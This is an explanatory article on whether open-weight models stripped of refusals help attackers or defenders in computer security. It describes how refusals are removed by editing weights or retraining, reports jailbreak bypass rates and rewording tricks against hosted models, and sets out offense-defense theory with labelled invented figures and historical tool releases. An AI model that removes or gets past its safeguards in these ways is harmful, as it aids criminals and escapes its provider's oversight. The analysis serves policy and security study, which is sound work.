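# Do refusal-stripped open models favor attackers or defenders in computer security?

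## What is a refusal-stripped open model?

A refusal-stripped model is an AI language model that someone has altered so that it rarely or never refuses a request. Most chatbots refuse requests that their developers judged harmful, such as requests for working malware. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and anyone with a copy can change how it behaves, including when it refuses. People share the altered copies online, usually under the labels "uncensored" or "abliterated" (a blend of "ablate" and "obliterate").

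Such a model could help either attackers or defenders in computer security. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, said in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that anyone can now run a state-of-the-art model and use it "for great things and terrible things". He counted cybersecurity research among the legitimate uses. A developer first publishes a capable model, and somebody later removes its refusals. Each of these two events may help attackers and defenders by a different amount, but people often mistake an argument about one for an argument about the other.

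### Weights, and who holds them

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, which developers call weights or parameters. Developers train a model by adjusting these numbers, often many billions of them, until it produces the kind of output they want. Michigan Public's report compares the weights to knobs and dials on a machine. Anyone who has the file of weights and a large enough computer can run the model.

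An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests to them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, describes the trade-offs between the two. An organization can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a particular task, pay only for the computing, and rely on it not to change suddenly. But the developer permanently gives up the ability to watch for misuse, choose who uses the model or withdraw it.

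Two OpenAI releases illustrate the last point. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, learned from outside evaluators that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month. It could have stopped distributing the model, but every existing copy would have kept working.

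### Refusals and deployment safeguards

Developers teach a model to refuse fairly late in its training. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model processes trillions of words and word fragments, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that it acquires most of its core knowledge there. Shorter rounds of training then shape its conduct, with people marking which requests it should decline and how. Both stages change the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights file gets the tendency to refuse along with the model's grammar and knowledge of programming.

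Deployment safeguards are protections outside the model. A provider can run classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers for signs of misuse. It can also keep logs, check customers' identities and close accounts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls such protections "system-level" safeguards and trained-in refusals "model-level" safeguards in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

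Refusals are the only safeguard that comes with a model's weights, because the others depend on someone standing between the user and the model. A person who runs a private copy has no account to lose, and no provider sees their requests. A developer can publish a filter alongside its model, but Casper and colleagues note that a user can trivially disable it. Refusals are only slightly harder to remove than a filter. They are part of the model, but AISI describes refusal training as often easily reversible for anyone with the weights.

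One model can also exist in both forms. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and serves it from its own computers. CAISI tested a downloaded copy and warned that the served version might give different results, particularly on safeguards.

### How people remove refusals

There are two general ways to remove a model's refusals. One is further training, which changes the weights until the model answers requests it used to decline. The other is to edit the weights directly to switch off the internal signal that governs refusing. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced this idea in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found such a signal in each of 13 open chat models and could switch it off with minimal effect on the models' other abilities.

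Later research suggests a more complicated picture. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven kinds of refusal and finds a distinct internal signal for each. The signals for safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble the signals for replies that a task is beyond the model or that a question is unclear. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarizes evidence that models use separable processes to recognize a request as harmful and to decline it. Some methods suppress the refusal but leave the model's internal signal of harmfulness in place.

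That separation fits the more general point that removing refusals unlocks what a model has already learned but teaches it nothing new. Much of the argument about attackers and defenders depends on this point. A model that could not find a flaw in a web browser before the change will not find one afterwards, though it will try and may produce a confident wrong answer.

People can raise that ceiling by other means. Casper and colleagues treat removing safeguards and adding harmful capabilities as two kinds of tampering. A person can do both to the same model, for example by stripping its refusals and then training it on material about attacks. Others blend a stripped model with a second model to improve its reasoning. When a stripped model outperforms the original on tasks the original never refused, the gain probably came from this kind of added training or blending, since the missing refusals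 do not explain it.

Developers would like to build in refusals that cannot be removed. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a safeguard in an open-weight model has to survive deliberate attempts to train it away, and methods for achieving this are promising but hard to make robust. Casper and colleagues think enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can realistically aim only to make removal burdensome.

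### Some terms from computer security

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that fixes a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch yet, usually because the software's maker does not know about it, so defenders have had zero days to prepare.

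ExploitBench, a public test that CAISI uses, shows how the first three fit together. It covers 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Attackers do something similar when they study a new patch to find the flaw it fixes, then target machines that don't have the patch yet.

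Defenders write exploits too. A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses before an attacker does. A red team is a group authorized to attack a system to test it, often by imitating a particular kind of adversary. Incident response is the work of containing a real attack, establishing what the intruder did and restoring the systems.

Attackers and defenders both write exploits, so it is often unclear from the text of a request which side sent it. When CAISI built a test of cyber refusals, it gave all 30 requests a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose because so many tasks in the field have both offensive and defensive uses.

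### Four cases that are easy to confuse

Press reports and policy papers often speak of AI "without guardrails". The phrase covers at least four situations, which differ in who runs the model and what still restricts the user.

| Case | Who runs the model | Refusals | Deployment safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-stripped open model | The user | Few or none, after modification | None that the user cannot switch off |
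| Open model that hardly refused to begin with | The user | Few, as released | None that the user cannot switch off |
| Jailbroken hosted model | The provider | Present, but a prompt got past them | In force |
| Hosted model relaxed for vetted users | The provider | Present, sometimes reduced | Loosened; the provider can still log and ban |

The distinction between a stripped model and one that rarely refused in the first place matters most when measuring the effect of removing refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building exploits but state no criminal purpose, even over exchanges of up to 300 messages. Somebody who stripped GLM-5.2 would also get answers to the openly malicious requests, but would gain nothing on those ten tasks. AISI similarly found that V4-Pro, an open-weight model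 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, occasionally declined a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form), but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past that.

The American AI company Anthropic criticized Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, more bluntly. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards" and reported that simple techniques got past its protections in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic sells competing models and has an interest in the comparison, but CAISI and AISI had found that the open models they tested that summer did exploit work about as readily.

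A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that a model answers something it would normally decline. Michigan Public's report describes users who rewrote a forbidden question as a poem. A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, so it lasts only as long as the prompt keeps working. On a hosted model, the provider's classifiers and logs keep running, and the provider can close the user's account and train the next version to resist. The techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models in the same tests. A jailbreak may also make the answer worse. CAISI found that the best public jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in GLM-5.2's responses.

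The remaining case is a deliberate choice by the provider. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say those defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI made its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, "more permissive and capable" in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both companies require organizations to register before using their models most capable of security exploits.

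A model may still refuse requests after the safeguards around it are relaxed. When CAISI measured the full abilities of Mythos Preview and two other American models, it used versions with the system-level safeguards off but the trained-in refusals still active. A hosted model may therefore refuse a vetted defender's requests, and the provider can see those requests. Anyone who runs a stripped model, whether a defender or a criminal, avoids both the refusals and the provider's oversight.

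### How common stripped models are

Most of the available counts come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that in July 2026 the site held more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Michigan Public reported in May 2026 that there were over 6,000 "abliterated" models alone, up from about 600 in 2024.

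Uploaders choose their own tags, so a search by tag alone misses some models. The AI security company 10a Labs combined keyword searches in several languages with the full catalogs of known uploaders, then used a language model to sort the results. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 12,360 repositories (pages that each hold a model or a dataset) published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were original stripped models, 8,164 were copies that other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers, and the rest were collections of training data and blends of several models. Because the copies are in many accounts and on more than one site, a model stays available after its first uploader takes it down.

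*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier academic study, counted 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on the site. The 10a Labs total a year later was only slightly higher, despite fast growth in between, so the two teams evidently counted different things. The study also reports an average of 15,461 downloads per model, but the ten most popular had at least 2.5 million each, which pulls the average far above the figure for a typical model.

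*Learning From the Best* (2026) counts 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on February 28, 2026, so the repositories that 10a Labs identified would be slightly under half of one percent of the total. The pace of production is better evidence of how easy removal has become. By 10a Labs' figures, people published about 89 original stripped models a month until November 2025. Then a programmer released a tool that automates the work, and over the next four and a half months the rate rose to about 338.

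Some people do run refusal-stripped models, though a count of files does not measure how many. Vicens reported for Reuters in January 2026, in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, that researchers had found hundreds of open models running on servers with their guardrails removed. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend a stripped model, about 16% of them cybersecurity tools.

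The count also doesn't measure what the models can do. About 41% of the entries that 10a Labs cataloged have between three and eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card. Stokel-Walker also found stripped versions of GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, but running one takes far more computing power than most home users have.

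## What is the offense-defense balance, and how could a freely available tool move it?

Attackers and defenders can download the same stripped models, so the number in circulation does not show which side gains more. Scholars of war have long studied a similar problem using the offense-defense balance, which compares how hard it is to attack successfully with how hard it is to prevent or withstand the attack. They developed the idea for armies and borders, and later writers adapted it to computer networks and then to the publication of research.

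### The price of attack and the price of defense

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that states that only want to keep what they have still arm against one another because many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could threaten any country with a coast. In his account, the severity of this dilemma depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage and whether anyone can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

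Jervis proposed measuring the advantage in dollars. If one side spends another dollar on forces that could attack, and the other side can offset them for less than a dollar, the defense has the advantage. If offsetting them costs more than a dollar, the offense does. Jervis asked separately whether there is an advantage in striking first with existing forces, but most later writers have concentrated on cost. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They were answering critics who held that the balance had no agreed definition and that nobody could measure it.

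The cost test carries over to computer security fairly well. If a free tool saves an intruder a week of work, we can ask how much extra work the victim must do to cancel the saving. The rest of the theory fits less well because it concerns states that arm out of fear of each other, while a gang that extorts money from hospitals does not act out of fear of them.

Jervis's history also gives a reason to distrust confident claims about which side is ahead, because European governments twice misjudged the balance by relying on the previous war. Before 1914, European leaders expected attackers to win quickly and easily, as Prussia had under Bismarck, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Britain and France expected that advantage to last, but in 1940 German tanks broke through in the Ardennes.

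### Tools that serve both sides

Jervis considered a fort almost purely defensive, because it cannot advance into another country, and weapons that depend on surprise almost always offensive. He thought the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga went too far when he remarked, at disarmament talks between the world wars, that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". But much equipment falls between the two. Anti-aircraft weapons can only hit planes that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses covering the battlefield.

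Some computer security tools are useful only for defense, such as a program that installs patches. But most skills in the field can be used for both attack and defense. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, counts penetration testing, which uses attack techniques to find weaknesses, among the best ways to protect a system.

An AI model that finds flaws and writes exploits belongs in this mixed class whether or not it refuses some requests. The wording of a request often does not show whether an attacker or a defender sent it, so removing refusals does not by itself turn a defensive tool into an offensive one. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders need AI with offensive skills because software that only detects flaws struggles to predict how an attack will happen. An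 AI that builds working exploits against its owner's systems can show which flaws an intruder would probably use.

Evidence that defenders use stripped models does not, however, show that publishing the models made defenders safer. Jervis wrote that French tanks, used properly, could have halted the German advance, but that France would not have needed them if Germany had had none. Similarly, a company may use a stripped model to find flaws that intruders can now find with the same model. The company is safer than if only the intruders had the model, but it may be no safer than before anyone had it.

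### One balance or many?

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favors the offense and nine that it favors the defense. Slayton thinks it is a mistake to look for one answer for all of cyberspace. She defines the balance as the benefit of attacking minus its cost, relative to the benefit of defending minus its cost. All four quantities depend on what each side wants and on how well its organization handles complicated technology. On this view, a balance exists only between particular adversaries in a particular kind of operation.

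Slayton grants that complexity helps attackers, because a large system has so many vulnerabilities that its owner is unlikely to find and patch every one before an intruder finds one. But a well-run organization can offset much of this advantage. It has complete access to its own system, which the intruder lacks, and it can check software for common errors before use, scan continually for flaws and install updates. Slayton attributes most failures of cyber defense up to 2017 to poor management.

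Slayton's test case in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* is Stuxnet, a self-spreading program that the United States and Israel designed to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment and that came to light in 2010. She estimated that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions, and that the operation set Iran's nuclear program back by less than three months. Her estimates challenge the many writers who had cited Stuxnet as proof that attack is easy. Most of the attackers' money went on intelligence. To damage centrifuges covertly, they had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure inside them. Engineers tend to pass such knowledge to one another without writing it down, so spies had to gather it in person.

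Slayton estimated that both sides valued the nuclear program at around $10 billion a year, so neither had much reason to be deterred by the cost. A determined attacker may spend more than the defender if the target is valuable enough.

The main cost for both sides was skilled labor: people who find and exploit zero-days, administrators who defend systems, and engineers who understand enrichment. A freely available model can do part of the first two jobs, but it cannot supply knowledge that the centrifuge operators never wrote down. By this reasoning, the model would reduce the cost of theft or extortion, which happen entirely on computers, more than the cost of sabotaging machinery.

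Zhuo and colleagues focus on those cheaper crimes. They consider a criminal who has technical skill but little labor and wants to maximize total profit across many victims. If each attempt costs almost nothing, the criminal can fail against most targets and still make money. Small or unusual systems that were never worth an expert's time then become worth attacking. Their owners are often the least skilled defenders, which on Slayton's account puts them in the worst position.

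The Stuxnet figures are rough and come from one unusual operation. The political scientist Brandon Valeriano objected that the case was probably an outlier. Slayton, in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), replied that influential cases deserve study even when they are not typical. That is a fair reason to study Stuxnet, but it does not make its costs a guide to ordinary crime, and Slayton says that breaching information systems is easy and relatively cheap. She also doubts that analysts will ever predict such costs precisely, because intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts. An organizer of the US National Security Agency's defense exercise told her that nobody had counted how many attempts a successful breach took.

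On AI, *Tipping the Scales* (2025) reaches a conclusion close to Slayton's. It argues that the net advantage will vary by tool and that choices about research and deployment can shift it.

### When both sides get better at once

Even a tool that helped attackers and defenders equally could change the outcome. Older definitions of the balance leave out this possibility because they imply a fixed ratio. If three dollars of attack just overcome one dollar of defense, for example, six must overcome two. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) drop that assumption. They treat an attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment, A, and the defender's, D. They then increase A and D in the same proportion and see whether F rises or falls.

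Doubling the budgets of both attacker and defender can favor the defender, even though the ratio between them stays the same. For example, an attacker can go around a wall that covers half of a border, so a defender who doubles spending to wall off the whole border gets much more than twice the protection.

Garfinkel and Dafoe applied this to the search for zero-days. Suppose a system contains N vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random and without regard to the other. The attacker can use only the ones the defender missed. As long as neither side's number exceeds N, the expected number of zero-days the attacker ends up with is

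A × (N − D) / N

When both sides search only a little, they seldom find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly every flaw it finds. As both sides search more, the attacker at first has more flaws to use. But the number of flaws is finite, and eventually the defender finds so many that few remain for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

The pattern holds only if the defender can cover nearly every point of attack and covering a point closes it to the attacker. Missile defense probably fails the first condition, because defensive missiles sometimes miss and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple calculation, doubling the missiles on both sides therefore doubles the expected number of hits. In software, meeting the second condition means that somebody must fix a flaw both sides have found,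 so that the attacker can no longer use it.

Real software may be on the part of the curve where attackers gain. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws that defenders find. If he is right, defenders who search harder take little away from attackers, and growth on both sides favors the offense. The best study available in 2019 of how often flaws are rediscovered supported Rescorla but did not settle the point. He was describing people searching by hand with modest tools, and a large enough increase in searching power could move software to the part of the curve where defenders gain.

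### A worked example

A small extension of the formula brings in the speed of repair:

Usable flaws = N × a × (1 − d × f)

Here a is the share of the N flaws that attackers find, d is the share that defenders find independently, and f is the share of the defenders' finds that they fix in time. The product d × f is the share of all flaws that defenders close before attackers can use them. When f = 1, the formula is the same as Garfinkel and Dafoe's. The figures below assume N = 100 and are invented to show only how the parts interact.

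| Invented case | a | d | Usable flaws if f = 1 | Usable flaws if f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides search little | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Both search moderately | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| Both search thoroughly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 |
| Before a new tool | 0.3 | 0.4 | 18 | 24 |
| The tool helps both sides | 0.5 | 0.6 | 20 | 35 |
| The tool helps only attackers | 0.5 | 0.4 | 30 | 40 |
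| The tool helps only defenders | 0.3 | 0.6 | 12 | 21 |

The first three rows show offensive-then-defensive scaling when defenders fix everything they find. Usable flaws rise from 9 to 25, then fall back to 9. If defenders fix only half of their finds in time, the number never falls. In general, if both sides find the same share x of the flaws and defenders fix a share f of their finds in time, the number of usable flaws peaks at x = 1/(2f). With f = 0.5, the peak is at x = 1, where both sides have found every flaw, so every equal improvement in searching helps attackers.

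The remaining rows add a tool that may raise each side's share by 20 percentage points. If it helps both sides and defenders promptly fix every flaw they find, usable flaws rise from 18 to 20, a small gain for attackers. If defenders promptly fix only half of them (f = 0.5), the number rises from 24 to 35. With prompt repair of every flaw they find, defenders could have kept the number at 18 by raising their own share from 40% to 64%. With f = 0.5, they could not have kept it at 24, because 25 flaws would remain usable even if they found every one.

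A tool that finds flaws equally well for everybody can still favor attackers if repair is slow. Slayton's point about management enters the calculation through f, because a model may help an organization find many more flaws, but the organization still has to write or obtain the patches and install them. If the model also speeds up repair, f rises, and the model could favor defenders instead.

### What the formula leaves out

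The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If all 30 flaws that attackers found in the fourth case were among the 40 that defenders found and fixed, attackers would have no usable flaws instead of 18. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the flaws found by automated tools may overlap more than those found by people, and that greater overlap would favor defenders. Overlap might be greater still if both sides ran the same downloadable model, which is an argument for making strong models widely available. The size of this effect is uncertain, because two users may well get different results from the same model if they give it different instructions or let it run for different lengths of time.

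N, the number of flaws, is also fixed in the formula, but programmers keep writing new ones. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's account, defenders gain a lasting advantage only if they find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

A count of flaws also doesn't measure harm, because a flaw in a popular browser can expose millions of people while another may affect a single abandoned website. After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to build an exploit, avoid detection and profit from the access. The formula treats all attackers as one, so it would still give 18 if a free tool let ten times as many criminals use the same 18 flaws.

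Many attacks need no software flaw, and the largest gap in Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis is that it leaves these for later work. For example, an intruder can trick an employee into giving up a password, and a model can write the message. It is hard to see how defenders could ever cover nearly all such attacks, because there is no finite list of ways to deceive people.

### Who can use what is published

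A free tool makes a person more likely to succeed only if they could not have got the same help elsewhere and can use it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) presents a framework for publication decisions based on these two conditions. The first depends on what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, which is when someone would have obtained the knowledge even without publication, for example by working it out alone or getting it from an associate. The second depends on the person's capacity to absorb and apply the knowledge, which depends partly on how much is missing from the publication.

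The people who benefit most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. They are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not skilled enough to have produced it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A scientific idea mainly helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, and trained weights especially help those who could not afford the training. Finished exploit code extends the zone to "script kiddies", novices who run attacks that others have written.

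In rough terms, an open-weight model would help attackers and defenders of intermediate skill the most. A large intelligence service may already have models or specialists of equal ability, and a complete beginner may not know what to ask for. As models do more of the work unaided, less skilled people can benefit too. Removing refusals lowers the required skill further, because users no longer have to know how to get around them. Those who already know how gain mainly convenience.

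Defenders also need a remedy. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many people will work on one after publication, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it can spread. By these measures, software flaws are unusually well suited to disclosure. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects less. Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers.

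Publishing a flaw helps defenders less in some other fields than it does in software. In 2003 a researcher published a method for deriving a building's master key from any ordinary key to the building. The only complete remedy was to abandon master-key systems, one building at a time, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Nuclear weapons research differs even more from software, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

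Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper because AI developers had adopted practices from the software field. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for several months and described this staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security profession's term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics drew on the same tradition when they argued that malicious people could easily build such a model themselves and that defenders needed access to prepare.

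Shevlane and Dafoe think the analogy is flawed because much misuse of AI exploits the way people deal with one another. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited employees' trust in a familiar voice, which is useful and very hard to change. Automatic detection might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and screening every call would be expensive and intrusive. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

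That conclusion applies only in part to models that people use for hacking. It was meant for cases like a model that writes fraudulent messages, whereas a model that finds flaws in code works in the field where problems are easiest to fix. But publishing such a model still differs from disclosing a flaw, which identifies one problem and often leaves the software's maker time to fix it first. Anyone can use a published model to find many problems that nobody has identified yet. Each needs its own patch, and the makers get no advance notice unless someone has already run the model on their code.

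### Released or withheld, stripped or intact

Whether a model helps attackers depends on what it is compared with. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes the procedure in six steps. The analyst specifies who would attack and how, works out the risk without open models, identifies existing defenses, provides evidence of the added risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

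When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier research on misuse, including cyberattacks, they found the evidence insufficient to establish the marginal risk. Some of the studies' disagreements arose because they had covered different steps under different assumptions. In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reported that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models. It adds that a comparison made on the day of release is not enough, because people keep modifying the model afterwards.

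The procedure concerns risk, but benefits to defenders should be measured against the same baseline. A new open-weight model helps a security team less if the team already has vetted access to a strong hosted model, and it helps an attacker less if the attacker can already jailbreak a hosted model.

The effect of stripped models can be judged by two comparisons. The first is between releasing a model's weights and withholding them. The second assumes the weights are already public and compares the stripped model with the same model with its refusals intact. Because anyone can strip a published model, a developer deciding whether to release one has to consider both effects together. For someone deciding whether to share or use a stripped copy of a model that is already public, only the second comparison is relevant.

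The formula shows why measuring them separately is useful. In the two invented cases below, N is again 100 and defenders fix everything they find in time. The cases start and end with the same figures and differ only in whom the refusals hold back.

| Invented case | Weights withheld | Released, refusals intact | Released and stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals hold back only defenders | 18 (a = 0.3, d = 0.4) | 25 (a = 0.5, d = 0.5) | 20 (a = 0.5, d = 0.6) |
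| Refusals hold back only attackers | 18 (a = 0.3, d = 0.4) | 16 (a = 0.4, d = 0.6) | 20 (a = 0.5, d = 0.6) |

In both cases, releasing the model and then stripping its refusals raises the number of usable flaws from 18 to 20, which is slightly worse for defenders. That total doesn't show whether removing the refusals itself helped attackers or defenders. In the first case, it helps defenders, because attackers had already found ways around the refusals while honest users had not. In the second, stripping them helps attackers, and releasing the model with its refusals intact would have left defenders better off than not releasing it.

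Comparing release with withholding also requires deciding how much else to hold constant. If rival developers have already published similar models, withholding one more changes little. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that as an excuse and advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Otherwise, each of ten developers could publish a model slightly stronger than the last and truthfully say that its release added almost nothing, even though together they had given attackers and defenders far stronger tools. Treating other developers' releases as fixed suits a single developer's decision, but the question of whether strong models should be freely available at all calls for considering those releases together.

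The right baseline for measuring the effect of stripping is the same model with its refusals intact, as people actually use it, including any rewording or repeated attempts that get past those refusals. A test that compares a new stripped model with an older intact one can't separate the effect of stripping from the effect of using a newer model.

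## What were the arguments over publishing attack tools?

Security professionals argued about free attack tools long before AI models could write exploits. Each notable release since the mid-1990s has raised much the same questions about whether attackers already had the methods and whether defenders would use the tool.

### SATAN

In *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it* (1993), Farmer and Venema suggested that administrators attack their own systems to find the weak points. In April 1995 they released SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), a free program that probed the computers on a network and listed the weaknesses it found. Their announcement, *What SATAN Is* (1995), explained that the program described each weakness and how to fix it, without exploiting it. They admitted that SATAN was a "two-edged sword", and they did not release their more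 intrusive tools.

The press was alarmed. One newspaper, quoted in *Quotes about SATAN*, a collection on Farmer's website, compared releasing the tool to giving away rocket launchers at libraries and schools. But Brown (1995), in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, reported that every flaw SATAN looked for was already public, though the information was so scattered that only dedicated administrators knew where to find it. Two days before the release, the CERT Coordination Center, a US team that helps organizations respond to attacks, issued an advisory, *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995). It warned that such an easy-to-use tool would raise the threat to any site that had not dealt with the known flaws, but it also told administrators that running SATAN would show them what an attacker would see.

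SATAN reduced the skill and time people needed to find flaws they could already have read about, so publishing a tool is different from disclosing a flaw.

Farmer could have restricted the program. In *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014), he recalls that his employer, Silicon Graphics, offered to give SATAN to its customers or develop it into a product. His other options were to drop the release or leave the company, and he left. He and Venema released it in stages, as OpenAI later did with GPT-2. According to the *Summary* posted to a mailing list for managers of Sun computers, selected expert sites were to get it on February 24, selected major sites on March 15 and the public on April 5. They refused to limit it permanently to "white hats", or well-meaning users. *Philosophical Musings*, part of SATAN's documentation, argues that undesirable people would get the tool anyway, while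 arbitrary limits would deny it to people with a legitimate need.

Nine years later, Arce and McGraw wrote in *Guest Editors' Introduction* (2004) that every system administrator regularly used network scanners and that those who didn't risked losing their jobs. That is good evidence that scanners are useful to defenders, but it does not show how many break-ins SATAN made easier in the meantime. The number may have been small, partly because SATAN was conspicuous. A commentator in *Quotes about SATAN* wrote that it showed up in a machine's log "like a rock concert".

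### Back Orifice

The next famous release was harder to present as a defender's tool. In August 1998 the hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow released Back Orifice, a free program for controlling a Windows 95 or 98 computer remotely. It could record keystrokes, capture the screen and read stored passwords. It did not appear in Windows' list of running programs, and people could attach it to another program so that it installed unnoticed. The group's press release, *Running a Microsoft Operating System on a Network?*, gave technical support and employee monitoring as the program's legitimate uses.

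Microsoft's *Information on the "Back Orifice" Program* (1998) replied that the program exploited no flaw in Windows, because a user had to install it or be tricked into installing it, and that customers who avoided software from unknown sources were safe. Cult of the Dead Cow (1998) agreed that Back Orifice used only documented features of Windows, but considered those features the problem, because they let any program a user ran read the stored passwords and hide itself. The group wanted Windows to let people control which files a program could reach, and accused Microsoft of ignoring security problems until critics forced the company to face them.

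Administrators who ran SATAN could fix most of what it found, but only Microsoft could redesign Windows, and its customers were at risk while they waited. Cult of the Dead Cow counted 35,000 downloads in the first few days and later reported 300,000, but it could not tell how many of the people who downloaded the program were administrators. Five weeks after the release, *Windows Backdoors Update* (1998), from the security company ISS, reported a "dramatic increase" in break-ins through such programs.

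### Three ways to disclose a flaw

The quarrel with Microsoft was partly about what makes a company fix its products. Under non-disclosure, someone who finds a flaw keeps it secret. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the details at once, sometimes with a working exploit. Under coordinated disclosure, long called "responsible disclosure", the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes after a patch is ready or a deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, set its deadline at 90 days in 2014.

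Each practice gives vendors a different incentive. A patch costs the vendor money, while a break-in mostly harms its customers. Under non-disclosure, the vendor can postpone the work indefinitely, and customers never learn that they are exposed. Full disclosure puts the most pressure on the vendor but leaves customers unprotected until it releases a patch. Coordinated disclosure with a deadline gives the vendor time to patch before the flaw is published without letting it delay indefinitely, although a vendor that gets repeated extensions is in much the same position as under non-disclosure.

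### Metasploit

H. D. Moore was working for a security consultancy in 2003 when he began Metasploit, a free library of exploits. In *Metasploit and Money*, his history of the project, Moore (2010) explains that most exploits on the internet were poorly documented and worked only under narrow conditions. Metasploit gave them a common design, so that a user could choose an exploit and, separately, what it should do once inside. The first version had 11 exploits, and by October 2006 there were 156.

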